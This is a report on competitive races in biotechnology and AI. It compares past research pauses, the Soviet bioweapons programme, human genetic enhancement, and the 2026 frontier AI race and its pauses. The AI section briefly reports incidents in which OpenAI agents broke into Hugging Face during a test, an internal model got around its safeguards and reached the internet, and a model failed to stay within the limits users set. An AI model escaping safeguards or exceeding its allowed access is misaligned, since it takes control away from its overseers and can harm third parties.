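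The Soviet Union signed the convention and soon began to expand its own programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to be civilian. Ken Alibek, its deputy director until 1992, says in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had secretly carried on too. In December 1991 he visited four American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme. He says his superiors wanted the delegation to report evidence of one anyway. He resigned and moved to the United States the following year.

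The United States and the Soviet Union had the two large biological weapons programmes, so when the United States ended its own, the Soviet programme had no serious rival. But Soviet scientists thought they still had one, so the pressure they felt did not fall. The Allies had likewise raced against a German atomic bomb programme that was making little progress. American intelligence may have encouraged the Soviet mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of secret American work on biological weapons.

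The belief that the enemy is doing the same is also a convenient excuse, and the people who ran the Soviet programme had some reasons for repeating it that had little to do with the United States. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who helped plan the expansion, describes in his memoir *Biowarrior* (2003) how Soviet biologists saw military money as a way to rebuild genetics, which Stalin's government had suppressed. The American programme may have mattered to them more as an argument for funding than as a threat.

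The Soviet programme was also careless when it had no real competitor. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) found that at least 66 people had died. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end, more than 22 years after Nixon's announcement. The US State Department says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

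### Few groups, a distant goal or little profit?

| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 | Mirror life | State weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups involved** | Probably dozens | Two leaders, and others able to follow | A few working towards it, none able yet | Two large programmes |
| **Did they know each other?** | Mostly | Mostly | Many did | No, both worked in secret |
| **Who paid** | Mainly the NIH | The NIH, for both leaders | Science agencies and charities | The two governments |
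| **Reward for finishing first** | Scientific credit | Credit, already won | Credit, but years away | A weapon the enemy lacked |
| **How long restraint lasted** | Seven months, then rules | One year | About two years so far | Since 1969 in the United States, never in the Soviet Union |
| **What ended it** | Agreed safety rules | New rules in some countries | Nothing yet | The Soviet Union never stopped |

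The number of groups does not explain this pattern. Restraint held among dozens of laboratories but failed when there were only two programmes. Small numbers probably helped scientists organise, since Berg could choose whom to invite to Asilomar. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace quotes, suspected that a voluntary agreement would be far harder to reach in today's larger field. But the two superpowers were an even smaller group, and neither could see inside the other's laboratories.

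Mirror life was easier to give up because it was a distant goal, but that can't explain the other two pauses. In 1974 laboratories could have done the forbidden experiments immediately, and in 2012 two laboratories had just finished theirs.

Low profits fit all three civilian cases better. Scientists stood to gain credit rather than fortunes, and a short delay that applied to everyone did not change who would get the credit. The insulin race shows how quickly these incentives could change. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, doubted that a similar meeting could settle later disputes, partly because economic self-interest often affects them and partly because people disagree about them on ethical and religious grounds.

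All three civilian restrictions were also narrow and left scientists with plenty of other work. In the two that have ended, a single funder paid for most of the research, so one agency's agreement could replace that of many laboratories. Three cases are too few to tell which of these conditions mattered most. They are also unrepresentative, because an appeal that everyone ignored would be much less famous than Asilomar.

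### More laboratories that could do the work

A funder's rules give less protection as more laboratories become able to do dangerous work. Suppose the main funder pays for 90% of these laboratories, and each of the others has a 1% chance of doing a forbidden experiment. With 100 laboratories, ten are outside the rules, and the chance that at least one of them does such an experiment is about 10%. With 1,000 laboratories, a hundred are outside the rules and the chance is 63%, even though the funder still pays for 90% of them.

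Cheaper DNA is one reason to expect the number of capable laboratories to grow. Companies now make DNA to order, at a price that has fallen from about ten dollars per letter of genetic code in 2000 to less than ten cents. A laboratory that once needed specialists to assemble a gene can buy it instead. RAND says the materials for mirror life are available worldwide and scientific skill is widespread, so it thinks secrecy would not work.

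AI may increase the number of able laboratories, but the evidence so far is mixed. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used an AI model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked. The team was expert and its laboratory well equipped, so the result is better evidence of what able laboratories can do than of how many there are.

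*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial can't show how much help more capable models would give, but at that time a lack of practical skill still kept most beginners from becoming even latent developers.

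Governments can also try to control the supply of DNA, since the companies that make it are far fewer than the laboratories that use it. Many of these companies check orders for dangerous sequences, and The Straits Times calls for such checks, among other safeguards, against mirror life. AI can make the checks less reliable. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reported that screening software missed many harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

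A single holdout can also undermine screening, as it can any agreement that needs everyone to take part. The companies in the main voluntary association say they provide about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes, but a customer they turn away needs only one willing supplier outside it. Some laboratories can already make short pieces of DNA on their own machines. As those machines improve, each laboratory that buys one becomes another supplier, and governments will have to decide whether to build the checks into the machines.

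## Is human genetic enhancement a race?

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already have their embryos' DNA tested before choosing which one to implant, usually to avoid a disease. Human genetic enhancement instead means choosing or changing genes to improve a trait such as intelligence or height. The tools are largely the same, so a developer could move from preventing disease to enhancement without inventing much. So far, few organisations are working on enhancement and there is little sign that competition is speeding up their work, though some writers expect governments or parents to race for it.

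### What the methods can do

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Suppose a score explains a share r² of the differences in IQ between people, which have a standard deviation of 15 points. Choosing the embryo with the best score out of n, instead of one at random, then raises the child's expected IQ by:

E(n) × 15 × √(r²/2)

E(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The formula halves r² because embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. The gains in IQ points are:

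| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 18.8 |

A typical IVF cycle yields 10 to 20 eggs, and only a few become embryos that a clinic can implant, so the top row is the most realistic. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the scores then available. Even the first two columns may be too high, because scores for intelligence partly reflect the homes that parents provide, so they predict differences between siblings less well. The last column matches the assumption in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which anticipated much better scores.

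Editing changes an embryo's DNA. The original form of CRISPR, a molecular tool, cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place, which sometimes deletes DNA or causes the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, rewrites single letters without cutting both strands. In a 2026 preprint summarised in *Article Watch, August 2026*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues at Columbia University report using base editing efficiently in human embryos without altering the chromosomes. Gefen (2026) writes in *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos* that nobody intended those embryos for pregnancy.

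*Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* reports from tests in mouse embryos that base editors can still change DNA letters next to their target. Editing can also leave an embryo with different DNA in different cells. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that a laboratory can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it may miss errors in the rest. These problems arise even in repairing one faulty gene, and enhancing intelligence would take many edits. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, an embryo would need 20 correct edits to gain four points. Embryo screening might achieve the same gain without changing any DNA.

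A third method, in vitro gametogenesis, would make eggs or sperm from other cells, such as skin cells. It has produced healthy offspring in mice but no human baby. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and fertilised them. About 9% developed for six days, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes. The team's technique uses a donated egg each time, so it could not supply a hundred embryos cheaply.

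A technique that could supply enough embryos would let parents select at the level shown in the bottom row of the table. Laboratories might also make new eggs and sperm from the chosen embryo's cells and select again, repeating this for several generations before anyone was born. Shulman and Bostrom thought that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add up to 65 IQ points, though diminishing returns would probably reduce the gain. The largest possible gains therefore depend on the method furthest from use.

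### Who is working on enhancement?

At least four companies have sold tests that rank embryos by polygenic score. Business Standard (2025) names Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, and Genomic Prediction began earlier. Some accounts also list Heliospect, but it has the same founder as Herasight and seems to be the same business. Nucleus and Herasight both offer to rank embryos by predicted intelligence. According to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, Nucleus charged $5,999 for a service that also covered heart disease, baldness and left-handedness. So about half of these companies sell enhancement, alongside tests for disease.

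The number of companies that want to edit embryos has changed quickly. Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive attracted attention in 2025, but WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reported in April 2026 that the first two had shut down. Bootstrap Bio, which openly promoted "smart genes", ran out of money. Manhattan Genomics closed after about four months because its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. Preventive has raised $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

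Two companies, Preventive and Origin, are known to be actively developing embryo editing for pregnancy. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) names both, while NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) is about Origin and mentions Preventive only in passing. Both companies say they want to prevent disease, and Tie rules out enhancing intelligence. At least three academic groups (one at Columbia, one in Oregon and one that studied the NANOG gene) have also edited human embryos, but to learn about editing or early development. By their stated aims, none of these companies or groups is editing embryos for enhancement.

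Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts the companies' account and told NPR that they are really in the business of improving babies. The small medical market gives some reason for his suspicion, because most couples who might pass on a disease can find a healthy embryo through screening. Undark cites a 2019 study of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples almost certain to pass one on to every embryo. Even at $1 million each, a dozen births would bring in only $12 million a year.

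More such couples live elsewhere, including perhaps thousands in sub-Saharan Africa at risk of passing on sickle-cell disease, though few could pay much. A company could also treat couples who produce very few healthy embryos. However, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, argued at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that editing embryos made sense only for enhancement.

### Law, punishment and a proposed moratorium

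Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020). They found relevant policies in 96, of which 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Five of those 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted the practice in general. Only 23 countries prohibited laboratory research on edited embryos, and 11 explicitly allowed it. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021. South Africa published research guidelines in 2024 that some readers took to permit implantation, although others argued that the country's law still forbade it.

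In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must approve trials of new treatments, but a rule that Congress has attached to spending bills every year for about a decade stops it from considering trials that involve edited embryos. Privately funded companies may still edit embryos in the laboratory, as a Harvard law professor explained in Jewish World Review. Tie hopes to persuade Congress to lift the rule, and some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration's support for IVF and deregulation could lead to a change.

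Patent holders can also restrict heritable editing through their licences. The Broad Institute, a research centre that licenses base editing and a related method, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using these methods to make heritable changes in people. Companies that buy a licence must accept this limit even where the law would allow such changes.

The only known births from edited embryos took place in China. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child with edited genes was born later. The embryos had no disease to correct, so the edit was arguably an enhancement. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work within days, and in 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison. Chinese investigators said he had sought fame and profit. No rival is known to have been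 close to doing the same, so his case is better evidence that one person can ignore a widely shared norm than that competition makes scientists careless.

On 27 May 2025, three gene-therapy organisations called for a worldwide ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. They also wanted stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for scientists who went ahead without approval, and limits on access to the necessary equipment (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). The statement has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*).

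These organisations mostly represent people who edit patients' non-reproductive cells, so they are asking their members to give up less than the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 did. They also have an interest in protecting public trust in their own field. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), a joint statement the three issued that November, warned that commercial ventures could damage trust in all genetic medicine. These interests don't make their safety concerns wrong, but they do make the organisations' agreement weak evidence of whether Preventive and Origin would hold back if the law allowed them to proceed.

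### Would states race for enhancement?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that once one country showed good results, others would feel they had to follow or lose out in science, wealth and military power. Small average gains could matter because they greatly increase the number of people at the top. If IQ follows a bell curve, about one person in 740 scores above 145. Raising everyone's score by five points would make it about one in 260. A government that thinks its future depends on a few exceptional scientists might find such a change attractive.

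In *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (The New Atlantis, 2025), Bill Drexel expects AI to make genetic prediction much better and fears that China will set the world's standards if it develops this ability first. China has large collections of genetic data, aims to lead in biotechnology by 2035 and has an official goal of improving the "quality" of its population. BGI, its leading genomics company, once ran a project on the genetics of IQ. It also developed a widely used prenatal test with the Chinese army, according to a Reuters investigation. In 2019, a Chinese laboratory put a human gene involved in brain development into monkeys. Six of the eleven animals died, and the researchers reported better cognitive performance in the others.

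This evidence shows interest and capability, but no state programme to enhance children. BGI's prenatal test screens fetuses for disorders, not high intelligence, and its IQ project is more than a decade old. Drexel also points out that the Communist Party's newspaper first praised He's experiment, but the government then imprisoned him and tightened the law. Local oversight has sometimes been weak. Hindustan Times' *China finds ethical flaw in gene-editing trial that led to child's death* reports that doctors at major hospitals can test some new therapies without the national drug regulator's approval. Authorities fired two researchers over that trial, which treated patients and did not involve embryos. Weak oversight could allow another experiment like He's even if the state did not want a race.

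Biberman and Moreno's Hastings Center essay, *How to Avoid a Genetic Arms Race*, is mainly about biological weapons and mentions enhancement only in passing, so its title can make it seem that there is more evidence for an enhancement race than there is. Biberman and Moreno are reasonably concerned that the treaty on biological weapons lacks formal verification, but they give no reason to think that states are competing to make children more intelligent.

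### Would parents race?

Parents might compete even if governments did not. Some advantages are positional, meaning they are worth having because others lack them. Being tall may help someone get noticed, but not if everyone else becomes equally tall. Better health, by contrast, is worth having even if everybody has it.

Suppose enhancement costs a family 5. It gives the child a benefit worth 2 whatever other families do, and an advantage worth 6 over children who don't have it. A family that enhances alone gains 3. If every family enhances, the advantage disappears and each loses 3. But a family that refuses while the others enhance loses 6, so it does better to join them. This is a prisoner's dilemma among parents, and it would work the same way whether one company sold the service or twenty did. If the benefit that doesn't depend on other families were worth more than 5, everyone could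 gain by enhancing.

Some evidence suggests that parents might respond to each other's choices. In *Public Views on Polygenic Screening of Embryos* (2023), Meyer, Tan and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that they were already using IVF, and 38% said they would probably use free screening to improve a child's chance of attending a top-100 college. Respondents were more willing when told that most other people used it. Answers to a hypothetical offer are a weak guide to what parents would do, but a positional race would depend on this kind of response to other people's choices.

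Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many parents to use enhancement reluctantly. He gave Undark the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a future child's skin colour. For now, the low use of IVF limits how far such pressure can spread. IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023. If each of those children gained four IQ points, the average for all newborns would rise by about a tenth of a point.

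### A reward that takes 25 years

Enhanced children would have to grow up before they could make a country richer or stronger. A child conceived in 2028 would turn 25 in 2053. By contrast, the United States tested an atomic bomb about three years after it began building the factories to make one, and AI companies now release improved models within months. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit that arrives in 25 years is worth 30% of the same benefit today, and at 10% it is worth 9%.

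The benefits would also arrive one person at a time, and no country would win them all by finishing first. If two countries enhanced every newborn but one started five years earlier, and people worked from 25 to 65, the leader would have at most five extra years' worth of enhanced workers out of 40, or 12.5% of the workforce. If each enhanced person gained four IQ points, the leader's average advantage among workers would never exceed half a point, and it would disappear 70 years after the leader began.

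But a slow reward can also make waiting risky. A country that falls behind in a weapons programme can hire more engineers, but it can't make children grow up faster. In the same example, a country that waited 25 years to see how the leader's first enhanced adults turned out could fall behind by up to 62.5% of the workforce. That means an average gap of 2.5 points if each enhanced person gains four points, or 12.5 if each gains 20. A race between states is therefore more plausible if making eggs in the laboratory allows much larger gains. Even then, a country that waited could learn something from school tests long before the children were adults, and it could try to attract skilled immigrants from the leader.

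Genetic enhancement would cost money at once, and most of the leaders who paid for it would have left office before it produced any scientists. Governments sometimes pursue slow population policies, and China kept its one-child policy for more than three decades. But that policy was meant to show some effects within years, because fewer births immediately meant fewer children to feed and educate.

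### Does the small number explain the low pressure?

Two developers of embryo editing are enough for a race if each expects to lose something important soon by falling behind. Fear of a single German programme was enough to drive the Allies' work on the atomic bomb. The small number of embryo-editing companies alone therefore can't explain the apparent lack of competitive pressure.

The Tullock contest described earlier shows how a slow reward could explain why there are few developers and little competitive pressure. With a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, five developers enter and their total effort is 80. If the prize arrives 25 years later, a 5% discount rate cuts its present value to about 30. Only two developers then enter, and their total effort is about 15. If all five still entered, it would be about 24, so most of the fall in effort comes directly from the delay and only a little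 from having fewer developers.

That calculation fits states better than companies, because a clinic's customers would pay long before their children grew up. Law and public disapproval matter more for companies because they shrink the market, which keeps new companies out and gives existing ones less to gain from racing. WIRED's account of the failures fits this explanation. Bootstrap Bio could not interest enough investors and Manhattan Genomics broke up over an internal dispute, so neither closed because a rival had won.

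Some people in the field want to move quickly. Berry said that with enough money, edited embryos might be implanted abroad in only 12 to 24 months, while the gene-therapy societies think the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. These plans look more like attempts to avoid American law than reactions to a competitor. If Congress lifted its restriction, the number of companies and the pressure on them would probably rise together, and it would be easy to mistakenly attribute all of the pressure to the extra companies.

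A better test would be whether Preventive sped up when Origin entered in March 2026, because the law did not change then. Preventive did not answer WIRED's questions about its progress, so outsiders can't tell whether it sped up.

Competition may already matter more in embryo screening, which is legal in the United States and brings in money immediately. Parents wait years to see how their child develops and never find out how the other embryos would have turned out. A company that honestly promises two IQ points could therefore lose customers to one that promises six. This is an inference from the companies' incentives. The spread of confident marketing does not prove it, since a seller with no competitors could exaggerate too.

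### Enhancement as an alternative to AI

Some people want to enhance human intelligence because they fear artificial intelligence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote genetic engineering, told Undark that AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world". He hopes that a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing this. Other advocates add that cleverer people could cure diseases and solve scientific problems, which are benefits that AI companies cite as reasons to keep developing AI. If people could have those benefits without AI, they might be more willing to support a ban on the most dangerous systems.

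The most obvious difficulty is timing. Even if a safe method existed today, the first enhanced children would be too young to do research for about two decades, and AI is advancing much faster than that. Advocates can reply that their plan is meant to accompany a long halt to AI development, but the halt would have to last for decades before enhancement helped, and governments would have to monitor one another throughout.

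Enhancement might also fail to reduce the demand for AI. Companies build AI to make money, and a government that fears a foreign rival won't stop building it just because its citizens may be more intelligent in 2053. Some of the enhanced children might become AI researchers and speed up the work. Advocates answer that greater intelligence would help people recognise the danger as well as build the technology, but nobody knows which effect would be larger.

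Critics also warn that success could start an international race for intelligent and politically loyal children. Supporters of wide access want to make the technology cheap and leave the choice to parents, so that no government could keep it for itself. That could limit inequality between countries, but more parents would feel pressure to enhance their children because their neighbours had. Such a race would at least be slow enough for governments to see one another's first enhanced children many years before those children became adults.

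## How many developers are in the AI race, and does their number drive it?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work in 2026 while competitors kept releasing models, although AI is where rivals should be most likely to make developers hurry. A handful of firms compete for the same customers and researchers, and outsiders test each new model as soon as it appears. An AI company therefore learns within weeks whether a rival has overtaken it, whereas a country might wait decades to learn whether genetic enhancement had worked.

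### Three ways to count

The smallest count includes only the three firms whose models have ranked first on Epoch AI's capability index: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three are American-owned, though Google DeepMind is based in London. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the top two models in November 2026 were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A second count adds the firms that are close behind. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Counting the firms within three months of the leader therefore gives three to five, depending on whether Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) qualify. Counting those within a year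 adds the best Chinese firms.

The third count covers everyone who trains large general-purpose models. Nobody keeps a complete list, but it would include Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia in the United States; ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi in China; Mistral in France; Cohere in Canada; LG and Naver in South Korea; and a state institute in Abu Dhabi. With the ten firms named at the start of the report, there are at least 22 developers.

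| Who counts | Total | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has held first place | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Within about three months of first place | 3–5 | 3–5 | 0 | 0 |
| Within about a year | 6–10 | 5 | 1–5 | 0 |
| Trains large general-purpose models | At least 22 | 8 | 9 | 5 |

The two middle rows are rough estimates. China has no developers in the first two rows but more than the United States in the last, so a count of American firms' foreign rivals means little without a cut-off for which developers to include.

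### How close are they?

The 17 changes of leading model that Epoch AI recorded, described at the start of this report, came about seven weeks apart. OpenAI's o1 has held the longest lead since GPT-4's, at just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

Short stays at the top can result from frequent releases, so they don't prove that rivals are close. Two equally good firms that each release one model a year swap places about every six months. If each releases a model every two months, they swap every month, though neither has become better at catching the other. The Decoder notes that leading models now replace one another faster, but with smaller improvements. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts only the times the lead passed from one laboratory to another and finds 12, or about one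 every three months since February 2024.

Gaps between scores are a better measure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points in September 2026 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 164. On Globaia's version of the index, the best score has risen from 122 in March 2023 to 174, or about 14 points a year. At that pace, a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress, though the two versions use somewhat different scales. The order also depended on the task, as Astra set a record in mathematics while Fable led by three points in software engineering. Each firm could therefore reasonably think it was ahead with some customers and behind with others.

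Open-weight models are further back. Epoch AI estimates that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, trails the closed models by six or seven months in cyber skills. A new cyber capability therefore stays with the few leading firms for roughly that long.

Followers keep the gap short partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. But followers can only copy models that leaders let people use. Leaders have begun to withhold some models, so public scores may now understate how far ahead the leaders are.

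### What it costs to stay at the front

Falling costs let more firms reach any fixed level of performance, but staying in front has become much more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is close to $40 billion a year. A newcomer with Anthropic's 2023 budget of $433 million would have about 1% of what Anthropic spends today. The world's new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so even an established firm has to double its purchases that often to keep its share.

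Chips limit Chinese developers more than money does, because the United States restricts sales of the best ones to China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Smuggling helps a little. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If smuggled chips explain the whole $3.2 billion difference, they cost about as much as Anthropic now spends on computing in a month.

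These costs help explain why dozens of firms train large models but only a handful compete for first place. They also give some rivals shared financial interests. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so Google benefits when Anthropic succeeds. Enmity, in the sense used earlier, is probably lower between these two than between either of them and OpenAI.

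### Did rivals change what developers did?

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 is the nearest thing to a test of how a new rival affects other developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the competition invigorating and said his company would bring some releases forward. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's methods. OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1, but it had announced that timetable in December, so DeepSeek can't have caused all of the hurry.

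DeepSeek's R1 is also better evidence of how competitors' closeness affects pressure than of how their number does. DeepSeek had been publishing models for over a year, so any count of active developers would already have included it. When R1 came out in January 2025, American firms learned how close DeepSeek was to them.

Newspapers have reported that competition shortened safety tests. The Washington Post wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing o3 had less than a week, whereas testers had spent six months on GPT-4. OpenAI had no close rival when it was testing GPT-4 and several when it was testing o3, so the reports fit the idea that pressure reduces care. But they rely largely on anonymous accounts, and OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests quicker,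 so care may have fallen by less than testing time did.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two companies have safety rules that take their competitors into account. One of them, Anthropic, originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version dropped that promise, and Anthropic would now delay only if it had a significant lead. In *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic finds that its models are unsafe and pauses, but the rule requires it to wait only until its two-month lead is gone.

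OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

The number of developers matters more to OpenAI's clause than to Anthropic's, because any one rival can trigger it. Suppose each rival has an independent 10% chance per year of doing so. The chance that at least one triggers it in a given year is 27% with three rivals, 61% with nine and 89% with 21. The last figure is probably too high for now, since few of the 21 could build a high-risk system. Anthropic's condition depends on the size of its lead. A company with a seven-week lead can wait about seven weeks under that condition, however many rivals it has.

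The argument for such clauses is that someone else will do the work anyway, perhaps less carefully. As before, it is weaker when every developer makes it. Each can relax its rules because another did, and the least careful firm then sets the standard for the rest, as in Polborn's model.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in 2026 while their rivals carried on. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and at the end of that month Anthropic said it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

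OpenAI went further in September. After an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits users had set. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that OpenAI had resumed training only recently, after cutting off the models' internet access.

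Anthropic and Google did not delay their products to match OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These launches don't show how fast either company was training new models in those weeks, because a company finishes most of a model's training before releasing it.

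Anthropic followed on 30 November, saying it had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model against theft and to make its behaviour more reliable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that over 100 more were following. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up part of the lost time.

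### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. At 14 index points a year, a complete stop of eight weeks would set a developer back about two points, as much as the gap between first and second place that September. The actual loss seems to have been smaller or temporary, because GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models in November. OpenAI could also improve models it had already trained during the pause.

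Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier delay. The sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, cites a post in which Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

Investors do not seem to have minded the November delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose about 7% in the morning on the day it announced the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the earlier article, puts the day's rise at 16%. The stock also joined a widely followed index that day, which obliged some funds to buy it, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the delay.

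Tech Trenches doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Only Anthropic knew the original date, and it alone will decide when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic's prospectus had already listed the delay as a risk to investors in October, and the products it was ready to sell came out on time. These are fair reasons to doubt that the pause proves self-sacrifice. But misleading investors can be a crime, which is some reason to believe the prospectus, and the newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something.

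### Incidents, law or reputation?

About as many firms were at the front of the field in late 2026 as in early 2025, and they were no further apart. Yet the companies that had shortened their tests in 2025 were pausing a year later, so something other than the number of rivals must have made them more careful.

OpenAI probably paused in August and September because of incidents, since each pause followed a failure that outsiders knew about or soon would. Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay, though its models had caused trouble earlier in the year. An Axios article reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that many employees of both companies thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Staff are scarce and can leave for a competitor, so they have some power over what a company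 does.

Law played little direct part in these pauses. The United States had passed no new AI safety law by the end of November, and no government had ordered the companies to pause. They may still have wanted to prevent harsher rules, or to look responsible while asking for rules that would bind everyone.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that reputation can make companies compete on safety. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which job candidates choose a company for its safety practices and tell the companies they turned down why, which pushes those companies to copy the practices. He says the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, but admits that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to set a good example gives others a reason to race too. Both effects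 could be real, but the evidence for Amodei's is mostly his own account of conversations with recruits.

Each new model costs far more than the last, and the journalist Reed Albergotti, cited by UA.News, argues that the laboratories also have a financial interest in a slower pace. A firm that would save money by slowing down may still feel strong pressure to keep up unless its rivals slow down as well.

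### Who wanted to slow down together?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and it asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

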